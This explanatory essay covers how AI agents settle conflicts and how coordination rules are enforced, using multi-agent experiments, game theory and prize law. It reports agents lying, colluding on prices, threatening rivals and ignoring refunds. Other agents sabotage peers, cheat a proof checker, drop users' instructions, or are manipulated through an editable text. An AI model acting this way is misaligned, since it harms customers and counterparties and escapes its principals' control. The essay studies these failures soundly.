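A developer can also train a model to stand up to hostile agents, as Anthropic did with Claude. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI models run vending-machine businesses and compete to make the most money. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in this simulation Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. It left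 out both kinds of training for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and according to Anderson the behaviour disappeared.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports slightly less positive results. It found no deception, but the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors had, and it earned less than they did. Anthropic had removed training in resisting other agents and training in doing business at the same time, so the result does not show how much each had contributed to the misconduct. The simulation also told its agents to do whatever it took to make money, and few real employers would write such an instruction.

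Anthropic acknowledged that the new model, which lacked the training, was more susceptible to scams, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's safety report. On one measure, the success rate of prompt injections rose from 0.07% for the previous model to 0.26%. Mowshowitz strongly suspects that the missing training is the reason. He objects that keeping a model honest by keeping it ignorant of dishonest tactics has serious downsides.

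The improvement in conduct did not last either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, a later model, lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies. In Andon's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

A comparison from August 2026 suggests that an agent can be honest and still be hard to exploit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the arena. In one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won.

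## What AI agents do when they are given no rule

People in courts, navies, standards bodies and AI companies wrote all the rules discussed so far. Perhaps capable agents could manage without them. An agent that understands its situation can notice that another agent is in its way, propose a solution and keep to it, and that solution may fit the case better than a rule written years earlier. If the lunch robot can explain that the soup is getting cold, and the parcel robot can reply that its documents aren't due for an hour, neither needs a rule about westbound robots. On this view, supplementary rules only compensate for the limits of weak agents, and better models will make them unnecessary.

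This argument combines three claims: that agents left to themselves reach some settlement, that they reach it before doing damage, and that it respects both their principals and outsiders. Experiments up to late 2026 support the first claim fairly well, at least for the newest models. They mostly count against the second, and the results on the third are mixed.

### Three copies with incompatible tasks

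Anthropic tested the argument fairly directly in its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). All three had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and followed each for four hours.

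Whenever one agent installed its own version, it undid another's work. All the models quickly took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work, and grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. Agents locked each other out, shut down each other's programs and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome into four kinds: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where every agent agreed to stand down or to decide some other way; and episodes that never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most episodes settled within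 two hours.

The agents that made peace had worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. In many of these episodes they apologised in notes left in the codebase, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

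The set-up was harsh. The three tasks could not all succeed, and at least some of the agents had administrator rights over the shared machine, which few companies would give to three unfamiliar agents. However, Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so such conflicts do happen. The harsh set-up also makes the truces more impressive, because Mythos 5 nearly always ended the conflict even though the agents had no rule, no judge and no introduction to each other.

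### Conventions that nobody designed

Agents that cannot negotiate may still settle on a common pattern if they meet often enough. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) studied this with the naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's instructions included its last five results but did not mention that it belonged to a population.

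With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on a single letter. Populations using three of the models did so by round 15, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In the early steps of a version with only two letters, an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 repeated its letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. Agents that follow this habit gradually spread whichever letter happens to be ahead.

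Testing one agent would not have shown which letter would win. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose between Q and M about evenly, picking M 50.8% of the time. By the third interaction M had risen to 56.3%, because the agents responded unequally to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped, and M then tended to win. A company that tests its robots one at a time could likewise miss a convention that appears only when hundreds of them are on the pavement.

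In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents developed anything. They point out that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last matching word, which makes further matches likely. They also suspect that the models are repeating what they have read about coordination games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models recognised it and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move, and many also predicted that the players would converge.

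Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the narrowing rule is a normal part of the game and works only on pairs. If every pair stuck to its first success, different pairs would stay on different letters, and the population would never agree. They also asked the models whether they were playing with one partner or a whole population, and the models always answered that it was one partner. Models that misread the game this way could hardly be following a remembered script for populations.

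Two robots can use a convention whether it is original or remembered from training, but a remembered one should work best between models with similar training. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found some sign of this. When all agents had the same ten names in the same order, they seemed to converge through a shared preference for certain names, with little negotiation. When each agent had the names in its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times longer in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so their populations reached agreement under the harder condition.

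In larger projects, some agents settle into working on separate files. In another of Anthropic's experiments, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared codebase. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most of these conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. Telling some teams which groups to form, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. The choice of model mattered more than the team's assigned structure, which gives some support to sceptics about rules.

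The naming game is much easier than an encounter in a corridor, however. Its players all have the same goal, lose only points for a mismatch, and can try again as often as they like. The robots have different goals and may have to settle the matter the first time they meet.

### Damage before the settlement

A truce at the end of an episode does not undo what happened earlier. Even the Mythos models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and in some episodes one of them won by force, reversed its actions and only then agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness does not necessarily improve along with other abilities. A more capable agent can use force more quickly, so the conflict before a truce may get worse as models improve.

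Two hours of fighting is tolerable on a test machine but would not be if the program dispatched ambulances. A short supplementary rule would have covered most of this: an agent that finds another agent changing the same system stops making changes and tells its user. Mythos 5 could follow this rule, since it usually stood down eventually and would only have to do so at the start. All three agents might then be waiting, like the two robots in Balashikha, but a pause does less harm in a codebase than on a pavement, and the old Python program would keep running in the meantime.

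Similar agents can also do damage without hostility when they all make the same sensible choice. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and each had to name its branch, a separate line of work within the project. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

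A harder problem than duplicate names arose in another experiment, where agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Engineers solved this problem decades ago with exponential back-off, the random waiting times that Ethernet uses. The agents could presumably have described the method, since it is in textbooks. But an agent that backs off while the others keep sending requests only lowers its own chance of getting a slot, and none of the agents had a reason to expect the others to back off too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such protocols, though it thinks the result would depend on how willing the models are to collaborate.

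A group of agents can also fail to stop bad conduct even when some of its members object. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They could send private messages, post on a public board and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but one agent discovered that the automatic checks would accept a proof that changed the meaning of the problem, so any problem could be made trivial.

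The trick spread through the group in about 27 minutes. The agents had honestly solved 37 problems by then, and they used the trick to close the other 34. The system closed a problem as soon as it had an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose its problem to a fraudulent answer. Kumari reports that 9% of the agents cheated, and another 5% joined in after following the rules at first. Another 24% raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed. The objectors confirmed the flaw, warned others, filed reports and proposed better checks without being told to. At least two stopped work in protest.

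Objectors outnumbered cheats, but they could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody was reading their reports at the time. These agents had a rule, so they were not in a gap in the usual sense. Their case is still relevant to gaps because it shows how little good judgment in a quarter of the group can achieve when the system rewards the opposite and gives objectors no way to act.

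Sometimes the only damage agents cause is waste. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real email accounts, chat, files and command lines, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, with four running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study aimed to find which failures can happen, so it did not measure how often they do.

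In one test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That is roughly half a novel's worth of text, and it costs little to generate. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other but kept talking afterward. One of them also set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. In the same series of tests, an agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and took about six minutes to sort out the mistake.

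### Whose interests the settlement serves

In several episodes of the language experiment, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by holding a tournament. Each agent's version of the program ran the same performance test, and the losers accepted the winner's language. This is much better than sabotage because the agents agreed on the method before they knew the results, everyone could check the scores, and the losers kept their word.

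The choice of test was less neutral than it looked. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for fast programs, reasoned that a measurable contest would probably favour it. It looked for criteria the others would accept and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". If the test had measured how easily the company's staff could maintain the program, another language might have won. A lottery would have avoided this problem but ignored differences in quality.

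A more basic objection is that the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking them. A user who requested TypeScript may have had a reason that no speed test measures, such as a team that knows only TypeScript. At least two of the three users would have been disappointed even if the agents had asked, because the program could end up in only one language. But asking would have let the users decide who should give way, or discover that two of them worked for the same company and had not talked to each other.

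An agent may well have good reason to stop before completing a task, and Anthropic thinks models sometimes should. An agent that concedes the codebase makes a decision its user could still have made if the agent had stopped to ask. In the earlier example of the taxi company and the hospital, the hospital's agent could accept a delay of up to two hours and had to ask about anything longer. With limits like these, agents could settle small matters by tournament and refer larger ones to their users. The many truces in which agents cleaned up and called for a person respected the users better than the tournaments did, though they caused a delay.

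A settlement can suit all the agents and their principals and still harm someone else. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as sellers with identical costs, where buyers chose the cheapest seller. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. No one had to enforce this convention, and only the buyers were worse off.

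A fair settlement also requires agents to volunteer what they know and to doubt what they hear. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If only the hospital's agent knows that a clinic needs the new feature by Friday, agents like these could easily agree on an order that makes the clinic wait.

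In a test of gullibility, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy however often the source lied, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The newest models are therefore better negotiating partners, both in judging reports and in sharing facts, but a company with an older model could lose a negotiation because its agent believed a false report or withheld a fact it should have shared.

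What agents settle on depends heavily on who influences them, as a case from Shapira and colleagues' study shows. A researcher asked two Claude agents to move a file, though neither worked for her. One refused and the other complied. When the two later posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation. They agreed on a more cautious policy, and the agent that had complied also asked their owner for guidance. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests, and the result protected their owner.

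In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent running on Kimi to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent stored a link to the text, which the researcher could still edit. After the researcher added to the text, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. A hash of the text, like the one the coding agents exchanged before adopting "shared files", would have revealed the changes. Agents that write their own rules evidently need basic rules for adopting and amending them.

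Agreement between two agents is a weak check if both reason alike. When a researcher claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account, two Claude agents rightly refused to believe it. But they confirmed their conclusion by asking that same account, where an impostor would have given the same answer, and then congratulated each other on their caution.

### Copies and strangers

Nearly all these results come from agents that share a model. In the language experiment, three copies of Mythos 5 made peace with each other. Each population in the first naming games also used a single model. *Agents of Chaos* used models from two developers, but on separate chat servers, and the agents in its main cases of cooperation ran on the same model. The two Claude agents also had the same owner, so their interaction was not strictly an encounter.

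Copies are in some ways a harder test than strangers. Eighteen out of thirty agents from different developers would be unlikely to choose the same branch name, and any difference between agents can help break a tie. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would. In other ways copies are an easier test, since each is likely to find the other's proposals reasonable.

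A version of the naming game suggests that agents running on different models can still agree. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) grouped 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and its agents started with memories filled with that label. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The instructions offered no reward for agreement. Across seven families, with 108 trials each, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label.

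Minegishi and colleagues explain this by giving each model a weight *w*, which measures how strongly it favours the majority label in its memory. If a label has a share *x* of what the agents say, that share grows at the rate

*wx* − *A*,

where *A* is the average of *wx* over all the labels, weighted by their shares. For Google's Gemma 4 models, the estimated weights are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the conversation, the growth rates are about +0.13, +0.05 and −0.18 for each complete turnover of an agent's memory. The smallest model's label therefore tends to lose ground from the beginning. Chance still matters, and the largest Gemma's label won 78% of the trials.

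When the researchers mixed three models of similar size, two from the same developer and one from another, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, so no model clearly dominated. This is encouraging for the claim that unfamiliar agents can settle on a convention. Their principals have more reason for concern, because a convention between unequal agents will tend to be the stronger one's. If the caterer's robots had the better model, the parcel company's robots might end up following the caterer's habits without anyone having decided that they should.

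A small group of stubborn agents can also overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one letter and then added agents that always used another. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured of two letters even without any such agents. In the other cases, the share of stubborn agents needed to replace the old letter ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A company that wanted its own robots to go first might need only a few that never gave way.

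Agents that don't know each other do worse when they get only one attempt. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a game in which two players must choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid most, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Both choices are reasonable, and each model would match a copy of itself, but the two would fail every time they played each other.

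Even copies of the same model can misjudge each other. In the game with the lamp and the two animals, GPT-5.2 originally took the safe option of revealing the animal about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was another instance of the same model, it revealed the animal only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it switched on the lamp, as if the two copies shared a code, but it did this for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

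Developers also differ in how firmly they train their models to stick to a task. Anderson thinks this will be hard to get right. Training agents for teamwork may make them too willing to go along with a group, even a colluding one, while training them to compete may make them exploitative and quick to fight. Anderson also warns that copies of a model tend to go wrong together, which is a reason to have a different model monitor them. An agent that yields easily and one that never yields may each behave well among agents like itself, but neither can tell in advance which kind it will meet.

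The 98% figure for Mythos 5 therefore measures how well copies of the model get along with each other. A truce needs every agent's consent, so a single agent that keeps escalating can prevent one. If one agent in four would never agree to a truce, a Mythos 5 agent that met two others at random would find both willing only 56% of the time (0.75²). Repeating the language experiment with models from three different companies would show whether the one-in-four guess is too pessimistic.

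## What makes a supplementary rule hold

An agent that has agreed to a truce, or learned a rule that people wrote, may still gain by breaking it. The corridor's tie-breaker is self-enforcing, so both companies follow it without policing. But suppose the building replaces it with "urgent loads go first", and each robot announces whether its load is urgent. The parcel company can then speed up its documents by calling them urgent even when they aren't.

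### When the next encounter is enough

Suppose each company earns an average of 3 points per meeting when both label their loads honestly, because the loads that matter most go first. If both call everything urgent, the labels are useless and each company earns 1. If only one lies, it earns 5 and the honest company earns 0. In a single meeting, lying earns a company more whatever the other does, although both earn more when both are honest than when both lie. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma* and write *T* for the temptation to cheat (5), *R* for the reward when both cooperate (3), *P* for the punishment when both cheat (1) and *S* for what a lone cooperator gets (0).

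Repetition can remove the temptation. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to a point in the next meeting compared with a point now. The weight is low if the company is impatient or if there may be no next meeting. Suppose each company labels honestly until the other lies, and lies in every meeting after that. Staying honest is then worth

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*).

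Lying now earns *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth

*T* + *wP* + *w*²*P* + … = *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both values by 1 − *w* and rearranging shows that honesty is worth at least as much as lying if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or one half. At exactly one half, each course of action is worth 6 points.

The two robots meet six times a day, so the weight on future meetings is close to 1 and the labels should stay honest. For robots that will never meet again, the weight is 0 and the condition fails. If both companies know which meeting is the last, they will lie in it, so honesty in the meeting before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. An agreement between the companies should therefore not have a fixed end date.

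Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 laboratory studies with 2,415 participants. By their seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round where the condition held, and 14% did where it didn't. One reason people may not cooperate even when the condition holds is that they doubt the other player, which the formula doesn't account for. If the caterer thinks the parcel company is as likely to lie from the start as to be honest, it risks getting 0, and the weight it needs rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

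Talking first reduces this doubt. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) found that players cooperated more when they could exchange non-binding messages beforehand. In the corridor example, a caterer that was 90% sure of the parcel company would need a weight of only about 0.51.

Lying for ever after a single offence is also too harsh for robots with imperfect sensors. In experiments where players sometimes received a false report of the other player's move, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that many players waited for two or three bad reports before retaliating.

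CNAS recommends self-enforcing rules for autonomous weapons and gives two examples from the laws of war. One is the ban on perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack. An army that breaks this rule teaches its enemy to ignore real surrenders. The other is the ban on giving "no quarter", which means refusing to take prisoners. An army that refuses teaches its enemy to fight to the end. But a fake surrender may well win the current fight, and the army that faked it suffers for it in later ones. These rules therefore depend on repeated encounters more than the tie-breaker does, and they are weakest when one side expects the war to end soon.

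### How strangers can have something to lose

Most agents on a shared network or a city pavement will rarely meet the same partner twice. They can still have a reason to behave well if their conduct affects how others treat them later, but only if others can recognise them. The identity features of agent protocols help less when it is easy to get a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that reputation alone may then fail to discipline agents, and that one owner can run many identities and have them rate each other.

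Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) studied online communities where people could change names at will. Cooperation could survive if newcomers accepted poor treatment until they had earned a reputation. In the corridor, a robot with a new name might have to wait for every other robot during its first month. This is hard on honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members come and go and sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium sustains much more cooperation.

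An alternative is to charge an entry fee for each name. A robot that lied at every meeting and took a new name each time would earn 5 points instead of 3, so a fee of 2 points would remove the gain. Others could then trust newcomers at once, although Friedman and Resnick note that a fee shuts out participants who have little to gain. They also describe free names that nobody can replace, which standard encryption could provide. Chaffer and colleagues want something similar for AI agents, a credential that an agent cannot transfer or discard. They argue that an agent could otherwise keep its skills and money while shedding its record and debts, much as a dishonest business does through a shell company.

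Once agents keep the same names over time, those that have never met can share records of how others have behaved. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, people in groups of four could see what everyone had done. When they met a new partner, they cooperated 89% of the time if that partner had just cooperated with someone else, and 62% of the time if the partner had not. In another experiment, with anonymous partners drawn at random from groups of 6 or 14, cooperation fell to about the level expected when partners meet only once.

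The simplest record, a count of how often an agent has cheated, does not always work. Agents with good records must be honest with each other but not with known cheats, because otherwise a bad record would carry no penalty. With the payoffs above, cheating an honest partner gains 2 points, while protecting oneself against a known cheat gains only 1. Both raise the count by one. That increase would therefore have to reduce an agent's later payoffs by more than 2 points to prevent the first and by less than 1 to permit the second, which is impossible.

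*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows when such counts can succeed. Let *g* = (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*) be the relative gain from cheating a cooperator, and *l* = (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*) the relative loss from cooperating with a cheater. The paper's tolerant strategy, which overlooks a set number of offences, sustains cooperation only if *g* is less than *l*/(1 + *l*). Here *g* is 1 and *l*/(1 + *l*) is one third, so the strategy cannot sustain cooperation. A host that logs every encounter could avoid the problem by not counting lies told to a known liar, but it would have to know who cheated first.

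A deposit works even for two agents that meet only once. Suppose each robot's owner leaves a sum with the building's management, which keeps the money if it catches the robot lying. If management catches one lie in four, a deposit worth 8 points cancels the 2 points gained by lying. Someone both companies trust has to hold the money and judge disputes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that users may be able to escape a commitment that depends on the agent itself if they shut the agent down, so the owner should pay the deposit before the encounter starts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents stake their reputation as collateral, but acknowledges that an agent without assets would start with no credit. It also proposes a separate reputation for each kind of task, since a good code reviewer may be a poor negotiator.

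The most durable party is usually the principal. A company still exists after it has deleted an agent, and a court can make it pay. Chaffer and colleagues point out that existing law can hold principals responsible for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly, and that maritime law has for centuries allowed claims against a ship itself when its owners are far away or unknown. Strangers need not know each other's names to hold a principal responsible, because an intermediary could keep the name of each agent's principal and release it only in a dispute, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

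Liability works better for rare, serious harm than for small losses, such as lunches lost in a corridor jam, where a lawsuit would cost more than the lunches. It also fails when the principal has no money, unless others will deal only with insured agents.

### Prize law and the submarine

European states combined several of these supports to control captains who were months away from any commander. *Prize law* governed the capture of ships in wartime. It began in the twelfth century and developed most between the fifteenth and the nineteenth. According to CNAS, it covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, when a captain could use force, what happened to the cargo and how to keep crews safe. It applied to warships and to privateers, which were private ships licensed by a state to capture enemy vessels.

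A privateer captain might never meet the same merchant again, so he had little reason to treat him fairly for the sake of future dealings. But he normally needed a prize court to confirm a capture before he could sell the ship, and the merchant could contest the capture there. The privateer's owners also had to post a bond, which they could lose if their crew broke the rules, and the privateering licence identified who was responsible.

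The submarine upset this arrangement. Before sinking a merchant ship, a warship had to stop it, inspect it and get everyone on board to safety. A submarine could not safely surface to do this, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. During the First World War, Britain made surfacing even more dangerous with Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as ordinary merchant ships. Germany repeatedly tightened and relaxed its limits on submarine attacks, then dropped them in February 1917.

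In the repeated-game condition, submarines lowered *R*, the value of keeping the rule. If *R* falls from 3 to 1.5 in the earlier example, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If *R* falls to 1, no weight below 1 is enough. Restating the rule does not change these numbers. A 1936 protocol confirmed that submarines must follow the old procedure, but the German and American navies both abandoned that procedure in the Second World War.

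CNAS observes that the rules failed to adapt to the new vessel. A rule that uncrewed boats must broadcast their position could fail in the same way. Broadcasting would do little harm in peacetime, but in a war it would help the enemy aim missiles at the boats. Negotiators would do better to limit such a rule to peacetime from the start than to let it collapse in wartime and perhaps cause other rules to collapse too.

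### Guns and ground on the China-India border

The border agreements between China and India show that one part of an agreement can hold while another fails. They limited military build-ups near the disputed line, and a 1996 agreement also banned opening fire within two kilometres of it. Nobody fired in the Galwan valley clash of June 2020, but twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four Chinese deaths.

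The ban on shooting was less tempting to break than the limits on moving troops and extending roads, so it was closer to self-enforcing. A side that quietly advances may keep the ground it gains, but one that fires first will probably come under fire at once, and both countries have nuclear weapons. This supports CNAS's view that the agreements probably limited the deaths, though fear of a wider war might have prevented shooting even without them.

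The restraint weakened afterwards. Soldiers fired warning shots that September, the first shots on the border in decades. In 2024 CNAS reported that some Indians considered the agreements nearly meaningless because both sides regularly broke them. It warned that breaking one part of an agreement can reduce trust in the rest. Two navies writing rules for drones could limit this damage by putting crew protections in a separate text that would stay in force when they quarrelled over patrol areas.

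### What others can check

Retaliation, records and deposits all require someone to find out who broke the rule. Outsiders can watch another country's drone but not read its software, and even a developer cannot tell from a large model's code how it will act in every situation. In his report for CNAS, Shugart divides the facts about uncrewed craft by how easily others can check them:

| Others can often check | Others cannot readily check |
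|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether the craft is autonomous or under remote control |
| Lights and markings | Its rules of engagement in an emergency |
| Radio broadcasts, by comparing them with other sensors | Which state owns it, or whether a company operates it for a state |
| Conduct in routine encounters | How many craft are in an area |
| Weapons, on some craft | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |

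The wording of a rule can determine whether outsiders can check compliance. They cannot enforce "autonomous boats must stay 500 metres from warships", because the owner can always say that a person was steering. "Boats without a crew must stay 500 metres from warships" covers the same boats and can be checked with a radar and a camera. Outsiders could not check compliance with Shugart's proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. The ban may still be worth having if neither side wants to put such weapons on a drone anyway, but it would be a poor test of anyone's good faith.

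Observers can miss violations even when the conduct is visible. An agent that breaks a rule once in 100 encounters on average has a 37% chance of completing 100 encounters without a fault. Routine encounters also provide little evidence of how an agent will act in an emergency, which gives a rival a reason to stage one. Shugart notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it responds. A rule that makes drones predictable thus makes them somewhat easier to exploit, so an agreement that relies on observation should also discourage such probing.

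Formal inspection would fill some of the gaps, but Shugart expects difficulty with China, whose experts tend to think verification favors the stronger side. They also tend to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust.

### False marks and certificates

A mark is useful only if those it doesn't accurately describe have little reason to display it. CNAS gives the example of a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. Another pilot can believe this signal because the missiles are visible. A painted stripe that means "autonomous" isn't tied to the software in this way, so anyone can add one or leave it off.

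Whether people will honestly use a mark that identifies a boat as autonomous depends on how others respond to it. If other ships gave autonomous boats extra room, captains of crewed boats would be tempted to display the mark too. If navies treated autonomous boats as acceptable targets because nobody aboard could die, owners would hide the mark. A mark that only means "I will pass on your right" is safer, since a lie would cause a collision that both sides want to avoid.

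Digital certificates can support claims that a mark can't, such as which tools a buying agent can use, how closely people supervise it, or whether it deletes confidential information after a deal. A digital signature proves who made the claim, but the claim may be false or out of date. Thieves can also steal an agent's credentials. *The Agent Economy* suggests watermarks that would let an agent prove which model it runs on. This would help a seller predict how the buyer's agent will behave, but not how any instructions the buyer had added would change that behavior.

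The certifier may be the weak point. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. An insurer would have a better reason to check if it had to pay for the damage caused by agents it certified.

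### Cooperation against customers

Whatever helps agents keep a good rule can also help them keep a bad one. A price cartel is a prisoner's dilemma among sellers, in which cooperating means charging customers too much. Suppose *n* identical sellers share the profit from a high price. One that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Then *T* is *n* times *R*, *P* is 0, and the condition becomes

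*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For the rule to hold, two sellers must give the next encounter at least half the weight of the present one, and eight sellers must give it at least 7/8. People who set prices once a season might not give it that much weight, but for agents that change prices every minute, the next encounter is almost as important as the present one.

Cartels also benefit from good verification. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a classic argument that secret discounts make collusion difficult, because a seller that loses customers can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen. A public record of every agent's prices would remove that doubt. Anthropic's selling agents matched each other's prices to the penny with only a public price list.

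Competition law is the main remedy for price collusion between agents, and it works best when people have made an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, an American poster seller, pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had agreed on prices and then programmed their software to keep to them. Agents that settle on the same high price without communicating are harder to prosecute, because American and European law both require an agreement or some form of contact, and merely responding to a rival's public price is usually legal.

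People who write supplementary rules can help by keeping them narrow. Agents for two furniture sellers may need a rule on who uses a loading bay first, but they don't need rules on prices, quantities or how to divide customers. A marketplace could share records of broken promises without showing sellers each other's latest prices. It could also test pricing agents together before admitting them.

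### People who never agreed

A rule between two companies can also burden a third. Suppose the caterer's and the parcel company's robots take turns in the corridor, and a laundry's robot, which is not part of the arrangement, has to wait until both have passed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the same concern, that commitments between agents may disadvantage people who are less able to use such tools.

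Under the general rule of international law, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. A similar rule for agents would protect a third party, such as a laundry, less than it seems to, because two large fleets can block a pavement without claiming any authority over others. The general rules help because they stay in force, so two companies cannot agree between themselves to cancel the duty to stop for people.

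Publishing the rule also helps, because the laundry can then plan around it, ask to join on the same terms, or complain to the building manager. Prize courts similarly let neutral shipowners argue for the return of their captured ships. But these courts belonged to the captor's own state, so they were not necessarily impartial. A building manager paid by neither robot company would be a better judge of the laundry's complaint.

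The agents' principals may need protection too, as when some of Anthropic's agents gave up their users' programming language after losing a speed test. An agent should get a person's approval before it accepts a settlement that changes its instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes software that detects when an action needs review and lets someone reject it. It also warns that people may approve a machine's proposals too readily and ignore a system that interrupts them too often. Agents should therefore have to ask only when a settlement would change their instructions, such as by abandoning TypeScript, and not for routine matters such as robots taking turns in a corridor.

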